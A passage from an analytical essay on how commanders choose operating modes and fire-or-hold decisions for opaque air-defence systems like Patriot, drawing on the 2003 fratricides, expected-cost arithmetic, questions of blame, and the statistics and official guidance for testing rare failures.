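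Wood presents the proposal as a sketch and says that only thorough research on real teams, with and without explanations, can show how much explanations help or harm. The closest thing to a trial of the training he has in mind took place years earlier and involved no machine learning. According to Armed Forces Journal, Hawley's team and the Army's air-defence school built a demonstration course for Patriot crews, with expert instructors and repeated, deliberate practice, and ran it with soldiers from an operational unit. Hawley reports positive results but gives no figures. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the new teaching method, which his team considered the most important part.

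## What choices does opacity leave a commander?

Even a well-trained crew has to fight with the system its army bought, and its commander has to decide how far to rely on it. The commander sets the operating mode before the attack, and may have hours to do so, but doesn't know which tracks will appear. When one does, someone may have only seconds to decide whether to fire or hold.

### Setting the mode

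A commander can put the battery in automatic or semi-automatic mode, or withhold its weapons. If its weapons are withheld, the battery still tracks objects and passes on warnings, but it can fire only if a higher headquarters authorises the shot.

| Mode | Gain | Risk | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Fastest response; tracks do not queue for the crew's attention | A wrong label leads to a launch unless someone stops it | Friendly aircrew and airline passengers |
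| Semi-automatic | A chance to catch a wrong label before launch | Late shots in a salvo, or approval without a real check | Aircrew if the crew approves too readily, people on the ground if it is too slow |
| Weapons withheld | Almost no danger to friendly aircraft from this battery | A missile may arrive before permission does | The people the battery defends, and its own crew |

The people most at risk from an air-defence system seldom choose its operating mode. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the air-power historian Benjamin Lambeth as saying that, after a Patriot shot down the Tornado in 2003, allied aircrews became noticeably more stressed whenever they flew within a Patriot's range. When a Patriot radar locked on to their aircraft, some pilots released chaff to confuse it, manoeuvred hard and called radar aircraft for help in breaking the lock. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air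 missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reports that one F-16 destroyed a Patriot battery's radar after the battery targeted the aircraft. A battery that frightens friendly pilots may therefore also endanger its own crew.

Failing to fire kills people too. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. According to preliminary reports, the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning to base (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers and injured dozens at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, according to U.S. Senator Tammy Baldwin's letter to Central Command (2026). It is not publicly known whether anyone there saw the drone and held fire.

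Letting an attacker through can also lead to friendly fire. The friendly fire that destroyed three F-15Es over Kuwait came shortly after the drone strike, when Kuwaiti forces were on high alert, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, a Czech report based on Wall Street Journal reporting. Defenders who have just missed an attacker are likely to fire sooner at the next doubtful aircraft.

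Semi-automatic mode is a compromise that can let legitimate targets escape. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) sets out the possible errors for a weapon that engages only if the operator and the machine both classify the target as unprotected. The weapon therefore does not engage in three of the four possible combinations of their judgements, whether the target is protected or legitimate.

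Suppose the software and the crew each mistake one friendly aircraft in ten for a missile and recognise nine missiles in ten, and the battery fires only when both identify a missile. If their errors are independent, the battery fires at only 1 per cent of friendly aircraft, but also at only 81 per cent of missiles. If the crew simply approves every label, the battery fires at 10 per cent of friendly aircraft and 90 per cent of missiles, the same as in automatic mode, but more slowly.

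### Fire or hold

Suppose that shooting down a friendly aircraft costs 20 and letting a missile through costs 80. The units are arbitrary. If p is the probability that the track is hostile, and an interceptor always hits, then firing has an expected cost of 20 × (1 − p) and holding has an expected cost of 80 × p. Firing is better when

p > 20 ÷ (20 + 80) = 0.2

| Probability that the track is hostile | Expected cost of firing | Expected cost of holding |
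|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 | 8 |
| 0.20 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 76 |

A commander who counts one missile as four aircraft should therefore fire at some tracks that are probably friendly. If the missile were heading for empty desert and letting it through counted as a loss of only 5, the threshold for firing would rise to 20 ÷ 25, or 0.8.

Engineers build the same calculation into software. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (2024) applies it to a drone that has spotted a vehicle and must either keep scanning or follow it. The penalty is 50 for following a friendly military vehicle and 75 for following a civilian one, and the software picks the action with the lowest expected penalty. These numbers are also notional. Somebody has to choose them, and *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with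 Automation* (2018) points out that an operator may choose differently from the organisation that deploys the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them, so the harm they had to weigh from wrongly holding fire included their own deaths.

The rule also needs a value for p, which opacity makes hard to estimate. Suppose that everything the crew knows, apart from the software's label, puts this probability at 0.1. If the label "missile" is based on sound data, it raises the probability to 0.95. If the data are faulty, the probability stays at 0.1. The screen looks the same in both cases. The crew should fire in the first case and hold in the second, but if it has no idea which case it is in, neither choice is clearly better.

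Under the ResQu model, an operator should require less evidence of their own before firing when a reliable system has classified an object as a target. This is sensible if the operator knows how reliable the system is at that moment, but an operator who doesn't know cannot tell how much less evidence to require.

A commander who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome would fire, because firing has an expected loss of at most 18, while holding fire could have one of 76. But this is a bad rule to apply repeatedly, because radar interference or a badly aligned antenna can affect many tracks at once. If ten doubtful tracks each have a true probability of 0.1 of being hostile, about nine are friendly. Firing at all ten would then have an expected loss of about 180, compared with about 80 for holding fire.

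The commander could instead estimate the chance that the data are sound. If that chance is q, the probability that the track is hostile is 0.1 + 0.85q, which passes the 0.2 threshold for firing once q exceeds about 12 per cent. But q is hard to estimate, because the system's peacetime record may be a poor guide to how it performs when the enemy is jamming the radar.

### The price of a second opinion

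Suppose the crew can spend 15 seconds asking an air controller, who has a different radar, what the object is. The controller answers "hostile" for 90 per cent of hostile objects and for 10 per cent of friendly ones.

| Controller's answer | Probability of "hostile" if the battery's data are faulty | If they are sound | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.10 | 0.95 | Unclear |
| "Hostile" | 0.50 | 0.99 | Fire |
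| "Friendly" | 0.01 | 0.68 | Unclear |

If the controller answers "hostile", the crew should fire whether or not its own data are sound. If the answer is "friendly", the crew still can't decide, because the label, if sound, would outweigh the controller's opinion. For a "friendly" answer to settle the decision, the check would have to mistake hostile objects for friendly ones no more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. A valid encrypted IFF reply might be reliable enough, since an enemy missile should almost never be able to send one.

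A commander willing to treat the battery's data as equally likely to be sound or faulty can do better. The probability then starts at about 0.53, and the controller's answer moves it to 0.91 or 0.11, so either answer is enough to decide whether to fire. The expected loss is 9.5 if the crew fires without asking and about 5.2 if it asks first.

But while the crew waits, it can lose the chance to stop a real missile. The check saves about 4.4, and waiting cancels that saving if it gives a missile about a 12 per cent chance of getting through when an immediate shot would have stopped it. With one slow missile and 47 seconds to spare, a 15-second wait may not reduce the chance of stopping it. But if the wait uses up the time for a second shot, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, the chance that a missile survives the battery's fire rises from 4 to 20 per cent, so the crew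 would do better not to ask. With the 900-metre-per-second missile, the crew has two seconds, which is too little time to ask anyone.

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) has a general formula for deciding which of a machine's outputs to refer to someone else:

J = C₁ × r × a + C₂ × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of outputs accepted without referral, r the error rate among them, C₁ the cost of an error, C₂ the cost of a referral and J the total cost per case. In the paper's trial, it was best to accept every output when an error cost little compared with a referral, and to refer many cases when an error cost 20 times as much as a referral. The formula uses the same cost for every referral and leaves out failures by whoever receives it. In air defence, however, the cost of a referral jumps once it is too late to launch.

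The check also has to be independent, and the second report on Nathan White's F/A-18 may not have been. According to Central Command's summary, which Ricks reported, one Patriot battery mistook the jet for a missile and told its headquarters, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports left everyone "increasingly confident", and headquarters ordered two missiles launched. (Hawley describes only an order to make ready.) Two Patriot batteries have radars and software of the same design, so one weakness could have misled both. If the second battery would have reported a missile whether or not one was there, its report added no evidence.

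This is a problem for the remedy proposed in *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025). Andrew Hill, of the U.S. Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, write about AI that recommends strategy. They expect commanders to face a choice between acting on advice they cannot understand and losing to an enemy who does act on it. They base their remedy on artillery practice, in which guns fire only when independently calculated firing data agree. They propose having several separately developed AIs work on the same problem, passing on only the answers that agree, and calling in a human when the answers differ.

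Checking one system's decisions against another's could work for air defence if the systems were independent. But models from two companies would still make the same mistake if both took their data from one faulty radar. When the systems disagree, someone also needs time to find out why, so for a fast missile, that person would have to decide beforehand what the battery does in the meantime.

### Patriot after the second shootdown

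Commanders faced a choice between these risks in April 2003. They had put launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado, but that had not prevented the loss of White's F/A-18. Burnham reports in *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated* that, three days after the second loss, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who commanded the coalition's air forces, said they had taken every measure to avoid such losses. He added that battlefield conditions did not always allow commanders to eliminate them.

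The Air Force then withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. By Hawley's account, this in effect took Patriot "out of the fight", because permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war, and "luckily", as he puts it, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

The withdrawal shifted risk from aircrew to the troops and bases that Patriot was defending. On the illustrative figures above, it was worth doing only if it saved more than four aircraft for every missile it let through. Up to then, Patriot had shot down two friendly aircraft and stopped at least eight missiles. At those rates, the withdrawal would have done more harm than good. But some missiles would have missed, headquarters might have authorised a few shots in time, and the Air Force may have expected fewer launches as the coalition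 closed in on Baghdad. No missile came, but that was luck and does not show that the decision was right.

A narrower restriction might have prevented further fratricide while still allowing valid shots, but it was hard to know where to draw the line. The crew had fired at the Tornado in self-defence, so a ban on self-defence shots would have covered that case, but not White's, whose aircraft was shot down after being mistaken for a ballistic missile. Allowing shots only at ballistic missiles would have meant trusting the label that had just been wrong. The Air Force stopped all shots because it could not find out within days which labels were reliable and under what conditions.

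The Defense Science Board later found that Patriot's operators should have had more say in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The Air Force's rule curbed the software but gave the decision to a headquarters further from the battery instead of to the crew.

### What a transparent system would leave

Some of this dilemma would exist even if everyone could see how the system worked. In the worked example, a commander who thinks the data equally likely to be sound or faulty should fire, at an expected loss of 9.5. With a perfect fault warning, the commander would fire when the data were sound, at a loss of 1, and hold when they were faulty, at a loss of 8, for an average of 4.5. So 5 of the original 9.5 came from not knowing whether to believe the label, and the other 4.5 would remain because the evidence is ambiguous even when everyone understands it.

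To recover those 5 units, the crew would need to learn that an input had failed, through a fault warning or access to another sensor's data. A readable set of rules would not be enough by itself.

Scarce interceptors make the choice harder with any system. If only a few are left and using one counts as a loss of 10, because another missile may follow, the threshold for firing rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The commander has to guess what the enemy will fire next, and an explanation of the software's reasoning would not help with that.

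Even an honest and complete explanation is useless if it takes 15 seconds to read and the crew has only two seconds to act. Chierici (2025), in *Intent at Hypersonic Velocity*, discusses fast weapons and opaque software as a combined danger, but he also notes that a weapon flying at more than five times the speed of sound looks so unlike an airliner that software may confuse the two less often. If so, automatic mode may be easiest to accept against the fastest threats, which leave the crew the least time. However, he warns that developers may have little data on such weapons, so the software could fail to recognise them.

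Chierici recommends a bias against action in ambiguous cases. This suits a drone looking for people to attack, because waiting is usually safer. But with a 0.5 probability that a target is hostile, an air-defence commander who holds fire accepts an expected loss of 40 to avoid one of 10. Chierici himself exempts "extreme point-defence scenarios" from human confirmation.

### Judgement as a limited resource

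A commander also has to think about later attacks. Wood and Rebera argue that a person has a limited capacity for judgement and can make only so many sound decisions in a given period, fewer when tired, stressed or overloaded. Rest restores this capacity, so "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision". An experienced commander uses less of it than a novice on the same problem.

They start from the view that, other things being equal, a commander should not use an opaque system. She should consider one if she expects that without it she would run out of the judgement she needs for her present tasks and could not recover enough for later ones. Even then, she should first try handing tasks to subordinates, quickly learning more about the opaque system or finding a deterministic one that could do the job. If she still has to use the opaque system, she should limit where, when and against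 what it operates.

In one example, a commander is watching an enemy mobilise aircraft and ground vehicles. She can cope for now, but a second front or sabotage behind her lines would overload her. Her deterministic systems can't take on enough of the work, and her colleagues are as busy as she is. She might let an opaque system analyse the surveillance data, or launch interceptors when preset conditions are met. Or she might let it handle the whole process from detection to firing, but only against missiles and drones. Each option reduces the judgement required of her by a different amount, but choosing between them also takes judgement.

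The argument's main strength is that it considers the harm that can come from refusing to delegate. An exhausted commander who checks every track badly may kill as many people as a machine would. There is also some evidence that software can reduce the workload. Chierici describes a U.S. Air Force exercise in which staff with AI suggestions dealt with twice as many problems as staff without them and found three times as many workable solutions, with error rates similar to those of humans. However, the Air Force was assessing its own tool, and the officers were choosing between plans without the pressure of a missile arriving in seconds.

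"Resource" is best read loosely, because Wood and Rebera need only claim that tired and overloaded people make worse decisions. That claim is much safer than the idea, once widely believed by psychologists, that every act of self-control drains a common reserve of willpower. In 2016, a replication by 23 laboratories found almost no such effect.

Wood and Rebera's preference for deterministic systems is harder to apply. Patriot's automatic mode runs on hand-written rules, so they would rank it above any learned system, yet the crews of 2003 did not know when it would fail. A better test is whether a given crew can predict what its own system will do. Wood and Rebera come close to saying so, since they would not let a commander deploy an opaque system without some understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make.

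The example also assumes that the commander has no better option. Years earlier, somebody decided how many crews to train, which radios to buy and whether the software would report its own faults. If a defence ministry pays for an opaque system by cutting crews, every serious attack will overload the remaining crews, and using the system will always look justified. The argument may then clear the commander of blame, but it doesn't justify the ministry's choices.

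Commanders may also misjudge their own limits. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues restricted people to six hours' sleep or less a night for two weeks. By the end, the participants performed as badly on some tests as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep, but they rated themselves as only slightly sleepy. Wood and Rebera rely on commanders to be honest and know their own limits, and on superiors to take the decision away from someone unfit to make it. An honest commander can still be wrong about how tired they are, and in a large attack the superior may be just as tired.

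One option is to set a rule for switching to automatic mode in advance, while everyone is rested. A unit could decide, for example, to switch against ballistic missiles once the crew has less than five seconds for each track. Wood and Rebera doubt that general rules can settle such a personal assessment, but they accept rules as a check on it. In air defence, the rule should probably carry more weight than they give it, because the number of tracks is much easier to measure than the commander's state of mind.

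The hardest objection to answer is that a last resort can become routine. The Army originally told crews to leave Patriot's automatic mode off except in emergencies, but by 2003 it relied on that mode in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in the 1991 war, but they led to no action at the time.

Wood and Rebera suggest detecting unnecessary delegation with an imagined meter that runs from 100, for full capacity to judge, down to 0. By their test, a commander who delegates tasks but ends the day well above 0 has delegated too much. This seems wrong for air defence, where a commander with 30 units left may have been prudently saving them for a night attack that never came. The test relies on how the day turned out, the same hindsight that Hawley saw in the Army's inquiry. It might work better to make automatic mode expire after a set time unless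 the commander renews it and records a reason. Wood and Rebera concede that they have no sure way to stop one particular task from always being delegated first.

### Who is to blame for a forced choice?

A commander can make the right decision and still kill a friendly pilot. If each track has a 0.5 probability of being hostile, firing is clearly better than holding under the values assigned here to each kind of mistake, but half the tracks the battery fires at will be friendly. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander doesn't, which Williams called agent-regret, and Williams thought we would doubt a driver who got over it too easily. A commander who chose the lesser evil is in a similar position, and may owe the pilot's family an explanation and an apology without deserving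 blame.

That applies only if the commander had no better option and had made a reasonable effort to find one. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case could perhaps have asked which mode his batteries were in. An Army board recommended a reprimand, but Central Command decided that "no disciplinary action was warranted", according to Ricks. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible. Nobody faced charges or discipline over the Tornado either, American Forces Press Service reported.

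A commander who sets a mode cannot blame the machine for the result. Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people control a weapon by limiting it before use, even if nobody can intervene afterwards. He compares this to setting an office thermostat. If he forgets that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and leaves the room too cold, the failure is his, because the thermostat did what he set it to do. Chierici is more worried because he thinks opaque software blurs the link between a commander's intention and what the weapon does.

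Wood's argument is the more convincing one for air defence, where the commander's intention is seldom in doubt. Commanders want to stop missiles and spare their own aircraft. But they may not know what a setting will do, whereas a person who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees knows roughly what will happen. The fewer consequences a commander could have foreseen, the more of the blame belongs to whoever supplied the system without explaining them.

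Thomas Aquinas held that a person can be forced to choose between two wrongs only if they have already done wrong themselves. In air defence, the earlier wrong is often someone else's. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint evaluation in March 2000, and that an exercise in April 2002 produced more simulated engagements of friendly forces. The crew that fired at the Tornado had about a minute, whereas officials who knew of these results, or of Hawley's warnings from 1992, had years to act.

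The officials can argue in their defence that two mistakes in an evaluation do not reveal how often a system will fail in war, and that large organisations receive many warnings that come to nothing. Hindsight can distort our judgment of officials as easily as our judgment of tactical directors. Hawley himself calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen in certain complex systems. But people can still be at fault for choosing to run a system in a way that makes accidents inevitable. The officials also had inexpensive remedies. Telling the crews about the misclassifications that testers had found would have required no new technology, and the failure to do so is the hardest to excuse.

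Inquiries tend to focus on the people closest to the launch. After the USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets, the Navy's investigators held the ship's commanding officer responsible, although they also found what Air Force Times called "a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment". His decision may still have been bad, and the officials who sent him to sea with unreliable IFF equipment can also be at fault without reducing his responsibility.

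An inquiry can also blame nobody. The Army's investigation of the Port Shuaiba attack indicated that air defences had failed but did not assign blame, according to KTBB's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* (2026). That may be fair if everyone involved did what they could with what they had, but much less fair if somebody had left them with too little, knowing that an attack was likely.

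## How much can testing prove?

Patriot's mistakes in tests and exercises before the 2003 war could not show how often it would target friendly aircraft in combat. Testers can find a fault in a system whose workings nobody can interpret, because they need to know only its input, its output and the correct answer. Showing that a fault is rare is much harder, and faults must be very rare in a system that tracks thousands of friendly flights.

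### Five kinds of test

The cheapest test uses recorded data. Developers run stored tracks or pictures of objects whose identity is known through the classifier and count the wrong labels. They can repeat this after every change to the software. But the recordings contain only what sensors have already detected, and the classifier is only one part of a battery. The American think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

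In a simulation, a computer models the radar, the attackers and the surroundings, so testers can create raids that nobody could safely fly. Testers of the American F-35 fighter depended on a simulator to run realistic scenarios with dense threats that they could not have completed in the open air, according to the *2024 Annual Report* of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees weapons testing.

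A hardware-in-the-loop trial, which connects the system's real computers and software to artificial signals, is good at exposing timing faults and mismatched connections. But if testers feed in the signals behind the antenna, they will not see interference between two radars unless someone has thought to simulate it.

A live firing tests the whole chain, from detection to impact, and can show that a battery hits what it should. In June 2025 a Patriot battery with new software found, tracked, classified and destroyed a manoeuvring target that carried jamming equipment, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). But test ranges keep friendly aircraft out of the line of fire for safety, so the firing provides almost no evidence about whether the battery would hold fire on aircraft it should spare.

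In an operational exercise, soldiers work the equipment while real aircraft fly overhead, and the shots are usually simulated. This is the best test for fratricide because it combines friendly aircraft, a working radar and a crew that can misidentify the aircraft or misread the radar.

| Test | What is real | What it shows best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The classifier and old sensor data | How often known objects get the wrong label | New objects; the crew |
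| Simulation | Often only the software | Large raids and unusual combinations | Whatever the simulator gets wrong |
| Hardware in the loop | Computers, software and data links | Timing and connection faults | Effects missing from the artificial signals |
| Live firing | Nearly everything except the enemy | Whether the interceptor hits | Danger to friendly aircraft |
| Operational exercise | Crew, radar and aircraft | Confusion between people, software and other units | Rare faults; a real enemy's behaviour |

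Live firings are scarce. DOT&E lists 22 test events for American missile defence in the year to September 2025, and a defender fired a real interceptor at a target in only three of them. DOT&E notes that range safety, security, cost and logistics limit live testing. A firing can also fail to produce useful data. In the same year the Navy attempted three test shots with a new anti-radiation missile, completed one successfully and then stopped to fix the problems.

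### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system has an unknown probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is very close to 3 ÷ n, which is easier to remember. The result is called the 95 per cent upper bound.

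| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A system that fails 14 per cent of the time has a one-in-20 chance of completing 20 live firings without a failure. The true failure rate may be far lower, but even an expensive series of 20 successful firings alone would not establish that. If one of the 20 firings failed, the result would be no stronger than what a system with a failure rate of about 22 per cent has a one-in-20 chance of matching or beating.

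In Iraq in 2003, Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 coalition sorties. At the same rate, an exercise with 1,000 friendly flights would have had a 95 per cent chance of producing no shootdowns. To show that the rate was below one in 20,500, testers would have needed about 61,000 flights without a shootdown.

Such numbers are less hopeless for friendly aircraft than for missiles, because a battery can watch ordinary traffic with its launchers switched off. Near an airport with 1,000 flights a day, it would pass 30,000 in a month. But flights on the same day share the same weather, routes and radar settings, so they are not independent. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this:

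effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If each day's 1,000 flights form a group and ρ is only 0.01, the 30,000 flights provide as much evidence as about 2,700 independent flights, and the bound rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 900. The flights would also take place in peacetime, without radar jamming.

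An average can hide a bad result in one set of conditions. If testers divide 30,000 clean trials equally among 100 combinations of weather, traffic and threat, each combination gets 300, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 per cent. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the number of conditions and scenarios an autonomous system might meet at "billions to trillions". A computer that simulated 1,000 per second would need almost 32 years to simulate a trillion.

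Testers therefore choose which combinations to run. For a system with twenty on/off settings, eight well-chosen runs can include every possible pair of values, which finds many ordinary software faults. But the invented rule-based classifier misclassifies a friendly jet as a missile only for a particular combination of speed, descent, course and missing IFF reply. Eight runs can include at most half of the 16 combinations of any four settings, so they could easily miss the one that causes this error.

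A system needs far fewer trials if engineers can read its rules. The invented classifier's rule about IFF replies holds for every track, so an engineer only has to check that the program carries it out. For a network with millions of weights, repeated trials may be the only option. A physical model also reduces the number of test firings an interceptor needs, because engineers can fire at two ranges and calculate what happens in between. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that machine-learning components may have no such underlying model, and so need comprehensive testing of the whole system.

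### Simulated trials count only if the simulator is right

A million simulated engagements without a failure would put the failure rate below three in a million, but only under the conditions the simulator models. Suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of interference that occurs in 1 per cent of real engagements, and the system fails in half of those. The real failure rate is then at least 0.5 per cent, and another million runs in the same simulator would not reveal it.

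Testers can find such gaps by comparing the simulator with reality. Suppose they check it against 200 real engagements, chosen to represent real conditions, and it reproduces all of them. By the same arithmetic, up to 1.5 per cent of real engagements may still differ from anything it models, and in the worst case the system fails in all of those. With only 200 real comparisons, the bound on the real failure rate therefore stays at about 1.5 per cent, whether testers run a thousand simulated engagements or a billion.

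The simulator still helps find faults, since a simulated failure is often worth investigating even if the model is imperfect. It is also the only practical way to test the system against a raid by fifty missiles. DOT&E accepts that live testing of every combat scenario "is simply not feasible" but wants testers to check simulations continuously against physical tests. Accreditation is the formal approval of a simulator for a particular use.

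For some important systems, that approval is missing or late. According to the annual report, the Missile Defense Agency, which develops much of America's missile defence, has had more of its models independently accredited than before but still lacks an accredited model for Patriot. The Navy received its first destroyer with the newest version of Aegis in June 2023 and expects to accredit the simulation for testing that version in fiscal year 2028. Until then, evaluators have to rely more on a small number of tests at sea.

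### Ten hostile tracks in a thousand

Error rates, like confidence scores, can mislead when the mix of objects in the sky differs from the mix in the test. Suppose a battery detects 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and its classifier correctly flags 99 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag about 10 hostile tracks and about 10 others, so about half of the flagged tracks would not be hostile.

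| | Flagged as hostile | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hostile tracks | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 990 other tracks | 9.9 | 980.1 |

A classifier can label 99 per cent of all tracks correctly and still give, on average, about 10 false alarms for every 10 true ones if few of the tracks are hostile. A crew that fired at every flagged track would then be wrong half the time.

This classifier scores well on two common test measures and poorly on a third. Its accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 99 per cent. Its recall, the share of hostile tracks it catches, is also 99 per cent. But its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is only 50 per cent. A system that never raised an alarm would miss every missile and still be 99 per cent accurate, because 990 of the 1,000 tracks are not hostile.

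When an alarm appears, a crew most needs to know the classifier's precision, which depends on the mix of hostile and other tracks. If testers had used 500 hostile tracks and 500 others, the same classifier would have given 495 true alarms and 5 false ones, a precision of 99 per cent. Developers have good reason to include many hostile tracks, because ten are too few to measure recall. But they can still report the two error rates separately and calculate the precision for several plausible mixes, since a single figure from an evenly balanced test is of little use to a commander.

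To reach 99 per cent precision among the original 1,000 tracks without missing more missiles, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless track in 9,900. To demonstrate that rate, testers would need to run it on nearly 30,000 harmless tracks without a false alarm. Rarer threats require a lower false-alarm rate, which takes more testing to demonstrate.

### Conditions that nobody tested

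A system's operating envelope is the set of stated conditions under which it has been shown to work. A good test record may be very weak evidence that the system will work outside those conditions.

The thirteen-number network illustrates the problem with unusual civil traffic. An airliner is landing near the battery at 80 metres per second, descending at 4 metres per second, on a course 3° from the battery. It does not answer the military IFF query. The network scores it 46 per cent "missile" and correctly labels it an aircraft. The network would label thirty thousand such landings without a mistake. Then an airliner on the same course loses cabin pressure and dives, flying at 200 metres per second and descending at 30. The network scores it 73 per cent "missile" and labels it a missile.

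Testing on ordinary landings could not have revealed this, however many the testers used. The four written rules would have classified the diving airliner as an aircraft because it was descending at less than 50 metres per second, though they would misclassify other cases.

A classifier trained to choose between "aircraft" and "missile" has to give one of those answers even for a new drone unlike either. Developers can add an "unknown" label, but they have to use examples they already have to teach the system when to apply it. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has also reported since 2021 that adversaries develop new threats faster than American testers can build flying targets and computer models of them.

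ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, argues that machine-learning systems are especially dangerous here because they give confident but wrong answers in conditions they were not trained for. A model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, it says, would do poorly on pictures of Russia or Germany. By contrast, it says engineers can specify and trace the behaviour of Patriot and Aegis.

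The danger is real, but the contrast with rule-based systems is overstated. Patriot's rule-based software misidentified the Tornado just as firmly, and readable rules let investigators trace the mistake only after the crew had been killed. A weakness can be found before an accident if testers try the condition that exposes it, or if someone spots it without a test. Readable rules help only with the second.

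Interference and deception also weaken the statistics. The 3 ÷ n bound assumes that real cases come from the same mix as the tests, but an enemy chooses some of the real cases and has good reason to look for those the testers missed. If a weakness appears in one condition out of a million, testers who sample at random will almost certainly miss it in 30,000 trials. An enemy who discovers it could create that condition in every attack. Testing therefore needs people who try to fool the system as well as many routine trials. These people can find faults, but if they find none, that result does not give a failure rate.

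Testing is even harder when a system changes in service. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a vehicle that got stuck on fallen branches and then taught itself to avoid brown surfaces, a change so small that people might hardly notice it. Test results for such a system are only a "snapshot" of how it behaved when tested. Even if developers make every change themselves, with a new version every month testers would have to run about 1,000 trials a day to complete 30,000 before the next version arrived.

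### When the test leaves the script

Crews have to cope with untested conditions as well. Hawley reported that in operational tests, Patriot crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. He gives no count of the errors, so we cannot tell whether they had become less common.

When every crew faces the same scripted sequence, testers can compare crews and software versions, and they can repeat a scenario until they have enough trials for statistical analysis. A crew that knows the usual sequence, though, may do well because it remembers the test. Unscripted events are closer to war, but each happens only once, so they are hard to use for estimating rates.

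The best compromise is probably to hide surprises in a scripted test. Testers could disable one aircraft's IFF, insert a false track or cut the link to headquarters without telling the crew when. If thirty crews all handled the same surprise correctly, testers could put an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the failure rate for that surprise. This would fall far short of proving the system safe, but it would be better evidence about situations like the Tornado's than twenty successful intercepts.

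### What official guidance asks for

The Pentagon now has guidance written specifically for testing autonomous weapons and AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, in which soldiers try a system under realistic conditions, and expressly includes missile defence. In 2025 the Pentagon added two guidebooks on testing during development, one for autonomous systems and one for AI, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

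The manual's most useful requirement is a set of test data that developers never see. Without it, they can keep adjusting a model until it passes. Suppose every version of a classifier fails on 1 per cent of tracks. Each version then has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 test tracks without an error. If developers try 50 versions on the same tracks, and the versions' errors are unrelated, there is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one will pass without an error, even though it is no better than the rest. The manual also requires the hidden data to include examples unlike those used in training.

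It asks testers to find out whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. The Patriot crews of 2003 would have struggled to pass that test. After a system enters service, testers are to help watch for changes in the data it receives and support ways of returning it to an older version or a safer mode.

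The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The department intends to add them when its test procedures are more mature. The autonomy guidebook covers systems with complex hand-written rules as well as learned ones, which is sensible given Patriot's history. But it leaves out decision aids that do not act physically, such as software that only advises a commander which drone to shoot at. Yet a commander with only seconds to decide may do whatever the software recommends.

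The guidebook is not a directive, and the department does not claim that the methods in it guarantee success. The guidebook says that no single kind of test provides enough evidence, and it recommends combining the results of different tests in a structured argument about the system's safety. This is good advice as long as the pieces of evidence do not all depend on the same unchecked simulator.

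### Fewer people to check

The office that issued the manual now has fewer people to apply its guidance. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E, saying that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported that the office would go from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members.

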